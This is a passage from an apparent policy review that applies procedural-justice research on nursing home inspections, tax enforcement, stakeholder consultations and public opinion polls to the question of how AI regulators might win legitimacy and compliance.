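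Walters and Bolger pooled 64 studies from 1990 to early 2018 in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*. Perceived fairness predicted legitimacy, legitimacy predicted compliance, and perceived fairness also predicted compliance directly. When they kept only the studies that followed people over time, the first two links remained but the direct one did not. Any effect of fairness on compliance would then have to pass through legitimacy, which would make it smaller. Following people over time shows which came first, but it doesn't rule out a third factor that influences both, such as stable respect for authority.

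Tyler reports that a 1997 study by Paternoster and colleagues found that people who felt the police had treated them fairly were more likely to obey the law over the next six months, when officers were mostly absent. This evidence about later behaviour is closer to what a regulator needs than a survey filled in after a traffic stop, but the researchers did not randomly assign who felt fairly treated.

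### Inspecting Australian nursing homes

Most AI rules impose duties on organisations, whose managers may feel fairly or unfairly treated. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) describe their study, *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, as the first quantitative test of procedural justice theory on corporate compliance. In 1987 the Australian government moved to take over nursing home inspections from the states and introduced 31 standards for the care residents received, from medical treatment to privacy and fire safety. Teams of at least two inspectors, one of them a nurse, spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home. They rated every standard as met or not, discussed the ratings with staff, and sometimes came back for more information if the staff disagreed.

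Inspectors visited 410 homes and returned to 341 of them, mostly 18 to 20 months later. Makkai and Braithwaite then surveyed the directors of nursing who had stayed in their jobs between the two visits. The main analysis covers 192 homes and measures whether each had improved, using the number of standards met at the second inspection after allowing for the number met at the first.

The directors rated the inspectors on consistency between homes, impartiality, respect for their rights and how easy it was to correct a mistake. They also rated their own control, meaning whether inspectors let them give their point of view and took notice of it, which is close to what other researchers call voice. Makkai and Braithwaite combined the five ratings into an overall fairness score from 0 to 10.

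Each extra point on this score went with 0.15 more standards met, with a standard error (the likely size of the random error in an estimate) of 0.20. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would mean meeting about one and a half more of the 31 standards, but the margin of error runs from roughly two fewer to five more. The study therefore can't distinguish a useful effect from none. The directors' estimates of the risk and severity of punishment did not predict improvement either, but homes improved more when inspectors reported encouraging staff and giving them credit. A rise of one standard deviation in this praise went with about one and a half more standards met.

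When Makkai and Braithwaite tested the elements separately, adding the accuracy of the ratings as a sixth, only control predicted improvement. If the six were independent and none had a real effect, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would be significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers had expected control to matter, though, partly from watching 58 inspections and partly because Thibaut and Walker's original theory was about control. A bigger problem is that the directors answered these questions after the second inspection, so a director whose home had just done well may have remembered the inspectors as better listeners.

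Another possible explanation is that directors with more control talked the inspectors into higher ratings. Makkai and Braithwaite think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because independent inspectors who rated the same 50 homes agreed almost perfectly.

The overall fairness score correlated much more strongly with directors' satisfaction with the inspection programme (0.54) than with the home's result at the first inspection (0.01) or the second (0.15). A fair regulator might therefore get little extra compliance but still make the industry less inclined to campaign against the rules, though this is a guess because the study did not follow the homes' lobbying. Makkai and Braithwaite also warn that directors in Australia were mostly content, agreeing with an average of 28.5 of the 31 ratings. Fairness could matter more in an industry where more people feel cheated.

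The head of an American nursing home association said that a manager who thinks a fine is unfair will take the money out of the food or medical budget and blame the regulator for what happens to the patients. In that case the company has paid its fine, but the manager's resentment has harmed patients who had no part in the dispute.

Braithwaite and Makkai also found that compliance improved after inspections in which managers believed they had been treated as trustworthy. They recommend that a regulator start with dialogue and trust, and turn to punishment when a firm abuses that trust. Fear of detection may still have a role. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, they interviewed 410 chief executives and found partial support for the idea that the likelihood of detection improves compliance, but none for the idea that the likelihood or severity of the sanction does.

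### Taxpayers who thought that they had done nothing wrong

Inspectors and the people they inspect expect to keep dealing with each other. Kristina Murphy, then at the Australian National University, studied what happens when an authority accuses people of abusing the rules. During the 1990s, tens of thousands of Australians invested in mass-marketed schemes that gave them generous tax breaks. In 1998 the Australian Taxation Office told them they had abused the system and sent amended tax bills to 42,000 people. Most resisted paying.

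In *An examination of taxpayers' attitudes towards the Australian tax system*, Murphy compared 2,301 of the investors with 2,040 taxpayers from the general population. The investors were more disillusioned with the tax system, more hostile to the tax office and more resentful of paying tax. Murphy attributes the resistance partly to the way the tax office had handled the schemes. In *Procedural justice, shame and tax compliance*, Murphy argues from data on 2,292 people accused of tax avoidance that their emotional reactions to punishment affect whether they comply afterwards.

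The comparison can't separate the effect of how the tax office handled the schemes from the effect of the bills, since the general taxpayers had experienced neither. People who had just lost a tax break had reason to be angry however politely they were told, and people who buy tax schemes may have been less willing to pay tax to begin with. The case is still useful because the tax office changed its position after investors had received the deductions for years. A regulator who reinterprets an AI rule after companies have built products around the old interpretation could expect similar complaints, and some of them might be justified.

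Murphy, Tyler and Curtis add in *Nurturing regulatory compliance* that people can accept an authority and still think the law it enforces is illegitimate. Earlier research had mostly studied views of the authority. Among the Dutch drivers Hertogh studied, views of the traffic laws predicted reported compliance better than views of the police did. An AI regulator could likewise treat developers fairly while enforcing a duty that their engineers consider pointless.

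### From nursing homes to AI developers

These studies measure individuals or small organisations, and none includes an AI developer. Some of the findings probably apply better to large developers than to the many businesses that only use AI. In one survey of professionals judging hypothetical corporate offences, fairness and legitimacy mattered only when managers had direct contact with the regulator. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a regulator can meet all of them regularly. A small business that uses a hiring tool may never meet an official, so its impression of the regulator will come from trade associations and the news.

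With so few companies, though, a tendency that holds on average is not very reassuring. If 190 nursing homes improve and two do not, most residents are better off, but if one of five leading AI developers ignores a safety duty, its model could cause most of the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

The stakes also differ. Nursing homes faced penalties that included a $2,000 fine and the loss of their funding or licence. A developer that delays a new model to complete a safety test may lose customers to a rival, and the goodwill from a fair hearing would have to outweigh that loss. Hamilton doubted that fair procedures could keep people loyal when the outcome was bad enough, and gave the example of citizens who could freely complain about a potato shortage but still had no potatoes.

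The nursing home directors who dealt with inspectors also ran the homes. In a large AI company, lawyers may deal with the regulator while engineers do the testing and executives decide when to release the model, so the person who feels fairly treated may have no say over compliance. Still, Makkai and Braithwaite cite a 1993 American study by Lind and colleagues in which people acting for companies in civil lawsuits were more likely to accept an arbitrator's award, rather than go to trial, if they thought the procedure was fair. Accepting an award ends a dispute, however, whereas a safety duty costs money every time the company trains a new model.

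Compliance with AI rules is harder to check than compliance with nursing home standards. Two inspectors can look at the same nursing home and agree on whether it meets a standard. An AI rule may require a developer to assess a model's risks adequately, and the developer knows far more about the model than the official who reads the assessment. Tyler (2009), in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, argues that the threat of punishment works only while people expect to be caught, so authorities need people who follow the rules willingly. By that reasoning, fair treatment should matter more for AI duties than for nursing home standards, because developers have more chances to cheat unobserved.

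The same difficulty makes it hard to tell willing compliance from a good imitation. *Regulating Aged Care*, a comparison of nursing home regulation in the United States, Britain and Australia, concludes that open defiance was a smaller problem than gaming and ritualism, in which homes follow procedures without improving care. An AI developer could do the same by writing long risk reports that never change its decisions about a model. If the regulator accepts such reports to keep relations friendly, it may come to rely on industry in the way critics accused the US aviation authority of doing. Braithwaite and Makkai's advice to begin with trust and punish its abuse therefore depends on the regulator's ability to detect the abuse, which for AI may require its own technical staff and access to the models.

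## Experiments on consultations dominated by business

A government writing AI rules needs the developers' expertise, but if it consults companies much more than anyone else, the public may conclude that companies wrote the rules. Several research teams have tested how people judge hypothetical decisions about cars, drinks, packaging and pollution when one side had most of the seats.

### Parliamentary hearings in three countries

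Rasmussen and Reher, in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, surveyed just over 3,000 people in each of Britain, the United States and Germany in 2019. Every participant read two short accounts of a parliament's decision, one about tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and one about limits on sugar in drinks. Before deciding, the parliament could hold a hearing and choose whom to invite from among business groups and "cause groups", which campaign for wider aims. The cause groups were environmental groups for the car decision and consumer groups for the drinks decision.

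A computer set the details at random. Parliament invited equal numbers from both sides, more business groups, more cause groups, or neither side, and then passed or rejected the policy. The text also stated whether the decision matched each side's wishes, and whether 55 or 70 per cent of the public was for or against it. Either side could plausibly have wanted either result. For instance, a car maker that builds no hybrids might oppose the tax cut, and so might an environmental group that objects to all cars.

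Participants then rated on five-point scales how far they agreed that the process was fair, that it was democratic, and that policy makers had taken the views of all relevant actors into account. Rasmussen and Reher averaged the three ratings and called the result procedural legitimacy. This measure is close to perceived fairness, but it doesn't cover whether people would accept or obey the decision.

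A hearing with equal numbers of business groups and cause groups scored highest. The score was 0.33 points lower when cause groups outnumbered business groups, 0.49 lower when business groups outnumbered cause groups, and 0.95 lower when parliament invited neither.

A fall of 0.49 in the average of the three statements is about one and a half steps in total. Someone who would have answered "neither agree nor disagree" to all three after a balanced hearing would now disagree with one or two of them. A scale from 1 to 5 is four steps long, so 0.49 is about 0.12 of its length. (Rasmussen and Reher divide by five and report 9.8 percentage points.) In the Swedish national sample, a referendum raised perceived fairness by almost the same amount compared with a council decision. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but inviting a balanced list of witnesses is much easier than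 holding a referendum.

People also preferred a lopsided hearing to none. Even the hearing dominated by business scored 0.45 points higher than a decision without either side.

### Pleasing the side with fewer seats

Rasmussen and Reher expected participants to mind an unbalanced hearing less if the side with fewer seats got the decision it wanted. The table, calculated from their coefficients, shows how far each combination of hearing and decision fell below a balanced hearing followed by a decision that both sides wanted.

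| Hearing | Decision pleased both sides | Only business | Only cause groups | Neither side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 0 | −0.23 | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| More cause groups | −0.35 | −0.54 | −0.51 | −0.67 |
| More business groups | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.53 | −0.87 |
| Neither side invited | −0.98 | −1.25 | −1.07 | −1.25 |

When the decision pleased both sides, a hearing dominated by business scored 0.50 below a balanced one. When it pleased only the cause groups, the gap was still 0.40, and the reduction of 0.10 was not statistically significant. Rasmussen and Reher conclude that a welcome decision can't make up for leaving people out. They cite a similar finding by Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo that people rated all-male panels as less fair even when the panels made feminist decisions.

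A decision that pleased only business widened the gap to 0.63. Parliament's decision therefore seems to affect how much a lopsided hearing lowers the score, which is −0.53 when it sides with the cause groups alone and −0.85 when it sides with business alone. A parliament that has already held such a hearing can limit the damage by siding with the cause groups, though Rasmussen and Reher are right that this doesn't restore the score of a balanced hearing. The evidence for the widening is modest, since it is one of only two significant results among the nine combinations they tested.

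### Why the result seems to matter less here

In the Swedish experiments, people's acceptance of a decision depended far more on whether it was the one they preferred than on the procedure. Rasmussen and Reher instead measured opinions of the process, and people have less reason to let the decision affect those opinions.

"Outcome" can also mean whether the participant got what they wanted, whereas the table above shows only whether the groups did. Rasmussen and Reher measured participants' own wishes separately, by asking for their opinion on each policy beforehand. Each step towards agreement with the decision, on a five-point scale, raised the process score by 0.16. Moving the four steps from strong disagreement to strong agreement raised it by 0.65, which is more than a hearing dominated by business lowered it. On these figures, a participant who strongly agreed with a decision made after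 such a hearing would rate the process about 0.15 points higher than one who strongly disagreed with a decision made after a balanced hearing. This is the same pattern as the Swedish finding that people rate a process lower when they dislike its result.

Public opinion also mattered. A decision that most people supported scored about 0.43 higher than one that 70 per cent opposed, whether support was 55 or 70 per cent. The Swedish study of politicians who listened found no such effect after controlling for each person's own preference. Rasmussen and Reher also controlled for this and still found an effect, perhaps because one of their statements was about democracy.

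A balanced hearing might raise acceptance a little by making the process look fairer. In the Swedish national sample, a full-scale rise in perceived fairness was associated with a rise of 0.467 in acceptance. Multiplying this by 0.12 gives a gain of about 0.06 of the scale, compared with 0.416 for getting the preferred decision. The 0.06 estimate is probably too high, because the link between fairness and acceptance is the least certain part of the Swedish model.

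### Open and closed consultations in a Belgian experiment

*Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making* (Beyers and Arras, 2020) measured acceptance directly. Beyers and Arras gave 2,138 Belgian citizens and 228 leaders of Belgian food, packaging, retail and hospitality companies a newspaper article about a new rule requiring organic packaging for all food. The article attributed the rule to the European Environment Agency, an EU body that in reality collects and publishes information and can't propose regulations. Every version described the benefit to the environment and the costs to companies and shoppers, and only the account of the consultation varied.

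In one version the agency had consulted nobody. In three others it had used a closed advisory committee made up of business groups, citizen groups or both. In the fifth it had held a consultation that anyone could answer. Participants rated how the agency had made the decision, how fair that process was and how fairly the agency had treated them. Beyers and Arras converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

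| Consultation | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Open to anyone | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Committee of both | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Citizens thought no better of a committee made up only of business groups than of no consultation. Rasmussen and Reher's participants, by contrast, clearly preferred a hearing dominated by business to no hearing. The most likely reason is that cause groups still had some seats at that hearing. If so, even a minority presence considerably improves how citizens see a consultation.

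Company leaders gave the mixed committee their highest rating too, although its lead over the business committee narrowly missed statistical significance. Only 4.4 per cent of the invited companies took part, leaving between 40 and 49 leaders for each version, so the figures for companies are rough, but they show no sign that companies want a committee to themselves.

Beyers and Arras had expected open consultation to do best, but citizens preferred the mixed committee by a clear margin. Readers of an article about a mixed committee learn that both sides attended, whereas readers of one about an open consultation learn only that both sides could have taken part. Earlier research suggests that business usually responds to open consultations in greater numbers. An agency that wants to look balanced may do better to appoint a balanced committee than to hold an open consultation, though agencies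 often do both.

### People who dislike regulation

The consultation made no measurable difference to whether citizens or company leaders accepted the packaging rule. Among citizens, approval of the procedure was strongly linked to acceptance of the rule, which was 0.51 higher at the top of the procedure scale than at the bottom. If better procedures caused that difference, the mixed committee, which raised approval of the procedure by 0.17, should have raised acceptance by 0.17 × 0.51, or about 0.09. The actual change was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.02. Much of the link must therefore arise because liking the rule leads people to approve of the procedure, unless the mixed committee also made some people less willing to accept the rule for another reason.

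This matters for the paper's most hopeful suggestion, that approving of the procedure helps right-wing people live with a rule they would otherwise reject. Beyers and Arras used participants' positions on a left–right scale as a guide to their general attitude to government regulation. Among citizens who thought poorly of the procedure, predicted acceptance of the rule fell from 0.72 at the far left to 0.36 at the far right. Among those who thought well of it, predicted acceptance fell only from 0.91 to 0.80.

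The pattern fits that reading, but it would also appear if right-wing citizens spoke well of the procedure because they liked the rule. Beyers and Arras accept that they haven't shown causation. A firmer test would compare right-wing readers of the article about the mixed committee with those who read the one about no consultation. Since the consultation had no average effect on acceptance, any gain on the right must have been small or offset by a loss on the left. Among company leaders, whose resistance matters most to a regulator, approval of the procedure did not reduce the effect of political views.

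The rule was popular, with average acceptance of 0.71 among citizens, and consultation might have more effect on a rule that divided people. Rasmussen and Reher describe laboratory experiments by Terwel and colleagues, published in 2010, in which students judged decisions about storing carbon dioxide underground. The students were less willing to accept a decision when an advisory body had included only industry or only environmental groups, and it made no difference which.

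### Advisory boards with a majority from industry

One American experiment found no loss of legitimacy when industry dominated. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists with agency research grants from its advisory boards, and several courts later ruled the policy illegal. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2020), an advocacy group, reports that the number of industry-affiliated members on the agency's Science Advisory Board tripled between 2017 and 2020.

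Árvai, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Industry-Dominated Science Advisory Boards Are Perceived To Be Legitimate*, described to participants boards with different proportions of academic and industry scientists, and recommendations based on a real board's deliberations. Participants thought that boards dominated by industry were keener to protect business, but they considered these boards no less legitimate and were no less satisfied with them. They rated boards higher on both legitimacy and satisfaction when the boards recommended stricter control of a risk.

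One possible reason is that the recommendation gave people a better basis for judgement than the membership did. Another experiment by the same researchers, which included no recommendation, allows a rough test. In *Public perceptions of federal science advisory boards depend on their composition*, Drummond, Gray and colleagues asked 900 American adults about a board that was 80 per cent industry scientists, 80 per cent academics, or evenly split. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the academic board more than the industry board to be unbiased, by 0.44 points, and to use the best available science, by 0.32 points. Membership therefore affected trust when people did not know what the board had decided.

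But Rasmussen and Reher's participants also knew the decision, and they still minded the imbalance. The subject may explain the difference. Most people can't say whether a tax cut for hybrid cars is the right policy, so they may judge it by who was consulted. A stricter limit on pollution, by contrast, looks like an environmental agency doing its job, whoever advised it.

Politics could also hide an effect. In the experiment by Drummond and colleagues, liberals gave industry boards worse ratings, while the most conservative participants rated the boards almost the same, so a sample with many conservatives would show a smaller average difference. But the experiment still found an average difference even though more than a third of its 900 participants called themselves conservative, so politics is unlikely to be the full explanation.

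People may also trust a scientist who works for a company more than a lobbyist who speaks for one. That would help explain why Árvai and colleagues found no penalty, although the lower trust in industry boards in the other experiment suggests the difference is only one of degree. The wording of the questions is a less likely explanation. People would probably give Rasmussen and Reher's statement about hearing all relevant actors a low score after a lopsided consultation, but Rasmussen and Reher analysed the three statements separately and got similar results for each.

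The explanation based on the recommendation seems the most convincing. If it is right, a strict rule from a committee full of company employees might attract little criticism, while a weak rule from the same committee would look like proof of capture. This is a problem for the committee that drafts technical standards for the EU's AI law, because people may object to its membership only once they dislike its standards.

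### Who minds, and who finds out

In their first paper, Rasmussen and Reher found a difference between the two sides that the averages don't show. Participants who thought business and cause groups equally rich and equally representative of society rated a hearing about the same whichever side dominated it. Those who thought business much richer, or much less representative, rated its dominance 0.8 to 1.0 points worse.

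*Public opinion towards interest groups* (Rasmussen and Reher, 2024) used the same survey to study how people's own loyalties affected their views. People who had joined, funded or volunteered only for cause groups objected more when those groups had fewer seats. People with the same links to business groups disliked imbalance in either direction about equally, as did people on the political right. Only people who strongly trusted business and distrusted cause groups preferred a hearing dominated by business. A government that invites too many companies therefore annoys the left and much of the centre and gains little credit on the right.

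Organised groups may divide in a similar way. In *A Double-Edged Sword*, Van Heerebeek and Bursens hypothesise that this is especially likely when a rule sets a goal and lets companies choose how to reach it. Companies may value the close contact with officials that such rules require, while public-interest groups may see it as capture. The hypothesis would apply to any AI law that tells developers to manage risks without specifying how.

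All of these participants were told, in neutral words, exactly who had taken part. Rasmussen and Reher acknowledge that citizens often don't know this. In a pilot study by Beyers and Arras, the first version of the article about no consultation left the subject out, and many participants complained that they couldn't answer the questions. The researchers then rewrote it to state that neither business nor consumer groups had been involved. The public doesn't have this kind of information about most real decisions.

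When the news does cover who was invited, someone has usually objected. Rasmussen and Reher mention a *Washington Post* article that accused a US Senate committee of stacking a hearing on college athletes' earnings with supporters of the sport's governing body. Critics choose which hearings to publicise and how to describe them. Companies can do the same, for example by claiming that an environmental group speaks for hardly anyone. The experiments show how people react once they believe a hearing was lopsided, but not how often they come to believe this or whose account they trust.

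The participants also had nothing at stake, since the decisions did not affect their taxes, their jobs or the packaging they bought. The Swedish field experiments suggest that effects shrink when the stakes are real. Participants also answered straight after reading, whereas an AI law can go through a public consultation, several hearings and years of work on standards before companies have to comply. By then people may have forgotten who attended the first hearing, or a series of hearings dominated by business may have hardened their view of the regulator.

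## Surveys and experiments on who should govern AI

The experiments on lopsided consultations dealt with cars, drinks and packaging. Researchers who study opinion on AI have mostly asked who people want to make the rules and what the rules should achieve. The answers don't measure perceived fairness, because someone can want a government agency to write AI rules and still think the agency wrote them unfairly. But a body that few people wanted to make the rules will probably find it harder to convince the public that it acted fairly.

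### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals had three features, with two randomly assigned versions of each:

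- the purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation;
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules;
- the rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Participants chose one proposal from each pair and then rated both on a scale from 1 to 7. They were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety. Having government rather than firms develop the rules added 2.9 points, and so did regulating internationally rather than nationally.

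Safety outweighed the other two features together. On these figures, people would choose a national safety rule written by firms about 53 per cent of the time, and an international rule written by governments to promote innovation about 47 per cent of the time. This resembles the Swedish finding that the content of a decision affects acceptance more than the procedure does, but the comparison is loose because the size of an effect in a conjoint experiment depends on the alternatives offered. If one option had let a single AI company write the rules for all its rivals, for example, the identity of the rule-maker might have mattered much more.

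The ratings come closer than the choices to measuring acceptance, and they varied much less. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply an average rating of about 4.8 for the most popular combination (safety, government, international) and 4.5 for the least popular (innovation, firms, national). Both are above the midpoint of 4, so on average people preferred the first but mildly supported both.

This weakens the paper's main political conclusion. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules in line with public preferences are more likely to be followed and to last, and that approaches like the current American one, which they describe as close to the least popular combination, may face more resistance. They did not test either claim. A gap of about a third of a point gives little reason to expect people to resist a law only because they would have preferred a different body to write it. The gap could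 grow, though, since participants who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety, and a serious accident could lead many more people to see AI that way.

The preference for government over firms also seems to have been weakly held. Lundgren and Tallberg presented the three subjects in random order, and the preference was about 4 points stronger in the second block of questions than in the first, and about 3 points stronger in the third. Since the average was 2.9 points, the preference in the first block must have been only about half a point. Perhaps people had no firm view on who should write AI rules until they had compared several proposals. The preference for safety did not depend on the order in this way.

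### Exceptions by country, subject and social position

Results differ greatly between countries, which the averages don't show. The table gives each feature's effect in percentage points, with effects that were not statistically significant in brackets.

| Country | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than firms | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
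| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |
| South Africa | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 |
| China | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this with research showing that people look to other bodies when their state is poorly equipped to govern a complex technology. Chinese participants preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, perhaps because both countries are ahead in AI and have more to lose from international limits. The experiment did not test these explanations. Some Chinese participants may also have been reluctant to tell a survey company that they would rather have firms in charge than the government.

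People also favoured government over firms by 4.6 points for AI in policing and 3.4 points for AI in warfare, but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace. International rules gained 5.0 points for warfare and about 2 points for each of the other two uses. A regulator that covers every use of AI may therefore have more support for some parts of its job than for others.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" participants, who were highly educated and had a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of the three. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. This analysis was exploratory, and most of the elite group were presumably not policymakers. But people with those jobs and degrees are more likely to sit on advisory committees or answer consultations.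 If these advisers and respondents resemble the elite participants, officials who listen mainly to them will underestimate how much the rest of the public cares about safety and overestimate how much it cares about who writes the rules.

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv ran another conjoint experiment, with a wider choice of rule-makers, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*. Between June and August 2024, they surveyed 45,135 adults in Britain, China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States about international AI agreements led by the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together. The agreements also varied in how many countries took part, how strongly they were enforced and what they covered. People preferred agreements that the UN led, that many countries joined and that had some means of enforcement.

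Every option in Gallego and colleagues' study was an international agreement, so participants could not choose national rules, the option Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese participants chose. The study also cannot show whether people preferred broad agreements because they thought including more countries was fairer or because they thought an agreement among 40 countries wouldn't work if the other 155 ignored it. Gallego and colleagues mention effectiveness as a possible reason.

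### Who should regulate AI and who should run it

The American public supports oversight of AI but is much less sure who should provide it. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report on a survey of 2,000 US adults by RAND, a research institute, in March and April 2025. Respondents rated how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. Of these, 48 per cent chose 10 out of 10, and 78 per cent chose 6 or more.

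Fathom's *AI Governance*, a polling summary from a nonprofit, criticises standard polls for asking questions that are easy to agree with because they mention no trade-offs. It describes a 2026 survey that asked people to choose between competing principles. Fathom's earlier polls had found that Americans wanted guardrails on AI but had little confidence that government or industry would deliver them.

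RAND asked people whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among those who named a type of organisation, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

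Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, and their regression partly supports this. For each extra point people gave to the importance of monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership rather than "none of the above" rose by about 23 per cent. The odds would probably have fallen if most people who chose "none of the above" were worried about AI and distrusted every body listed. But the list had no "don't know" option, so the answer must include both people without a view and people who rejected every body listed.

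Richer people were more likely to choose an organisation. People in households earning $100,000 or more had nearly three times the odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above" as those in households earning less than $25,000. An agency that polls the public on its plans may therefore hear definite views mainly from better-off people.

A bigger problem is that Sargent and colleagues asked who should run AI systems, so the answers don't show whom Americans would trust to write the rules. Someone who wants private firms to run the systems may also want the government to inspect those firms strictly, just as an aviation authority inspects airlines. They gave reasonable grounds for the wording. They thought the public would have clearer views on who should run the systems than on the design of governance, and some proposals would let only approved organisations operate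 the most capable models.

### American polls in autumn 2026

Later polls asked about regulation more directly. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found in October that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 per cent wanted less. People then chose up to three bodies that they most trusted to regulate it:

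- independent experts outside government and the AI industry: 48 per cent;
- a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration: 33 per cent;
- AI companies: 21 per cent;
- an international organisation, such as one run by the UN: 21 per cent;
- none of those listed: 17 per cent.

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment let people choose only between government and firms, which left out the most popular answer. That may help to explain the small difference it found, at least in the United States. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans, also conducted in October. When asked about acting in society's best interest in the development of data centres, 71 per cent did not trust big technology companies at all, and 59 per cent did not trust the national government at all. If people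 distrust both, handing the rules from one to the other won't satisfy many of them. However, the question was about data centres, and someone angry about electricity prices may have different views on safety tests for AI models.

"Independent experts" is also an attractive label, and the poll did not ask who would appoint them or what powers they would have. Experts can't fine a company unless a legislature authorizes fines. Many specialists in advanced AI have worked for AI companies or taken their money, so independent ones may be hard to find. The experiments on American science advisory boards suggest that people would trust a panel less if they learned that industry scientists dominated it, at least before they knew what it had recommended.

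Distrust extends to politicians. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Few people thought either main party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. The disapproval figure partly reflects people's general opinion of Trump, so it isn't good evidence of how they judge his AI policy, let alone how he made it.

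A September poll of 1,502 registered voters came close to asking about voice. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported for the news site Semafor that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Who Decides, a nonprofit founded by Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, sponsored the poll. Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, explains that a campaign group funded partly by OpenAI's president had spent more than $7.6 million against Bores in a congressional primary, which he lost.

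The choice the poll offered matters more than the sponsor's interest. Few people would answer that billionaires should decide, and the comparison left out Congress, regulators and experts. When Navigator offered experts, more people chose them than any other option. People may want the public to have the final word and still prefer that someone else do the detailed work. That would fit "stealth democracy", the view that Arnesen's experiments seemed to support, though none of these polls tested it.

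Another obstacle to turning these results into lasting laws is that people have other priorities. Voters in the Semafor poll ranked AI last among 13 issues. In Navigator's polls, the share who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent in October 2026, but 61 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living. Gioino compares this to gun control. Most Americans have wanted stricter gun laws for decades, and close to 90 per cent in both parties support measures such as background checks, but Congress rarely acts. Broad support may protect an existing AI law, since repealing it would be unpopular, but it doesn't ensure that one passes.

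### Three public consultations on AI

Governments that want public input usually publish a document and ask for comments. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared such consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. They classified the respondents, checked how officials had publicised each consultation and looked for signs that the comments had changed anything.

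| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Advanced AI models that anyone can download |
| Open for comments | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Written responses | 510, of which 447 public | 73 | 326 |
| Individuals | 161 | 1 | 241 |
| Companies and trade associations | 136 | 18 | 39 |
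| Universities and research bodies | 66 | 42 | 25 |
| Nonprofits | 65 | 3 | 17 |
| What followed | A published response linking concerns to measures | A final roadmap six days after comments closed | A report that did not show how comments had shaped it |

The categories differ slightly between countries. Colombia's form asked people which sector they worked in, so most of the respondents Aaronson and Moreno count under academia or business may have been speaking for themselves.

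Companies and trade associations outnumbered nonprofits by just over two to one in open consultations in Australia and the United States. Participants in the experiment on parliamentary hearings disliked that kind of imbalance, but nobody chooses who responds to an open consultation. The two-to-one ratio excludes individuals, who sent 74 per cent of the American comments. About a third of these comments were anonymous, and the anonymous ones strongly supported open-source AI.

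Aaronson and Moreno criticise all three governments for reaching less than 1 per cent of their population. This is a poor test, because a consultation can hear from very few people and still be representative. A citizens' assembly of a hundred randomly chosen members, for example, would be more representative than 300,000 comments organised by one campaign. Their evidence on outreach is more persuasive. The Colombian ministry published its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and at least one respondent had trouble finding it. The US Commerce Department agency asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few.

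Australia did more, running 12 live events with about 550 participants in total, including an online town hall with 345. Its consultation overlapped with the publication of an official inquiry into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made people more willing to comment on AI, so the government's efforts may not fully explain the higher turnout.

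Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments changed its policies in response to the comments. Colombia's ministry told them that its staff had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. An American official said in a speech that the agency had listened to concerns, but did not describe them.

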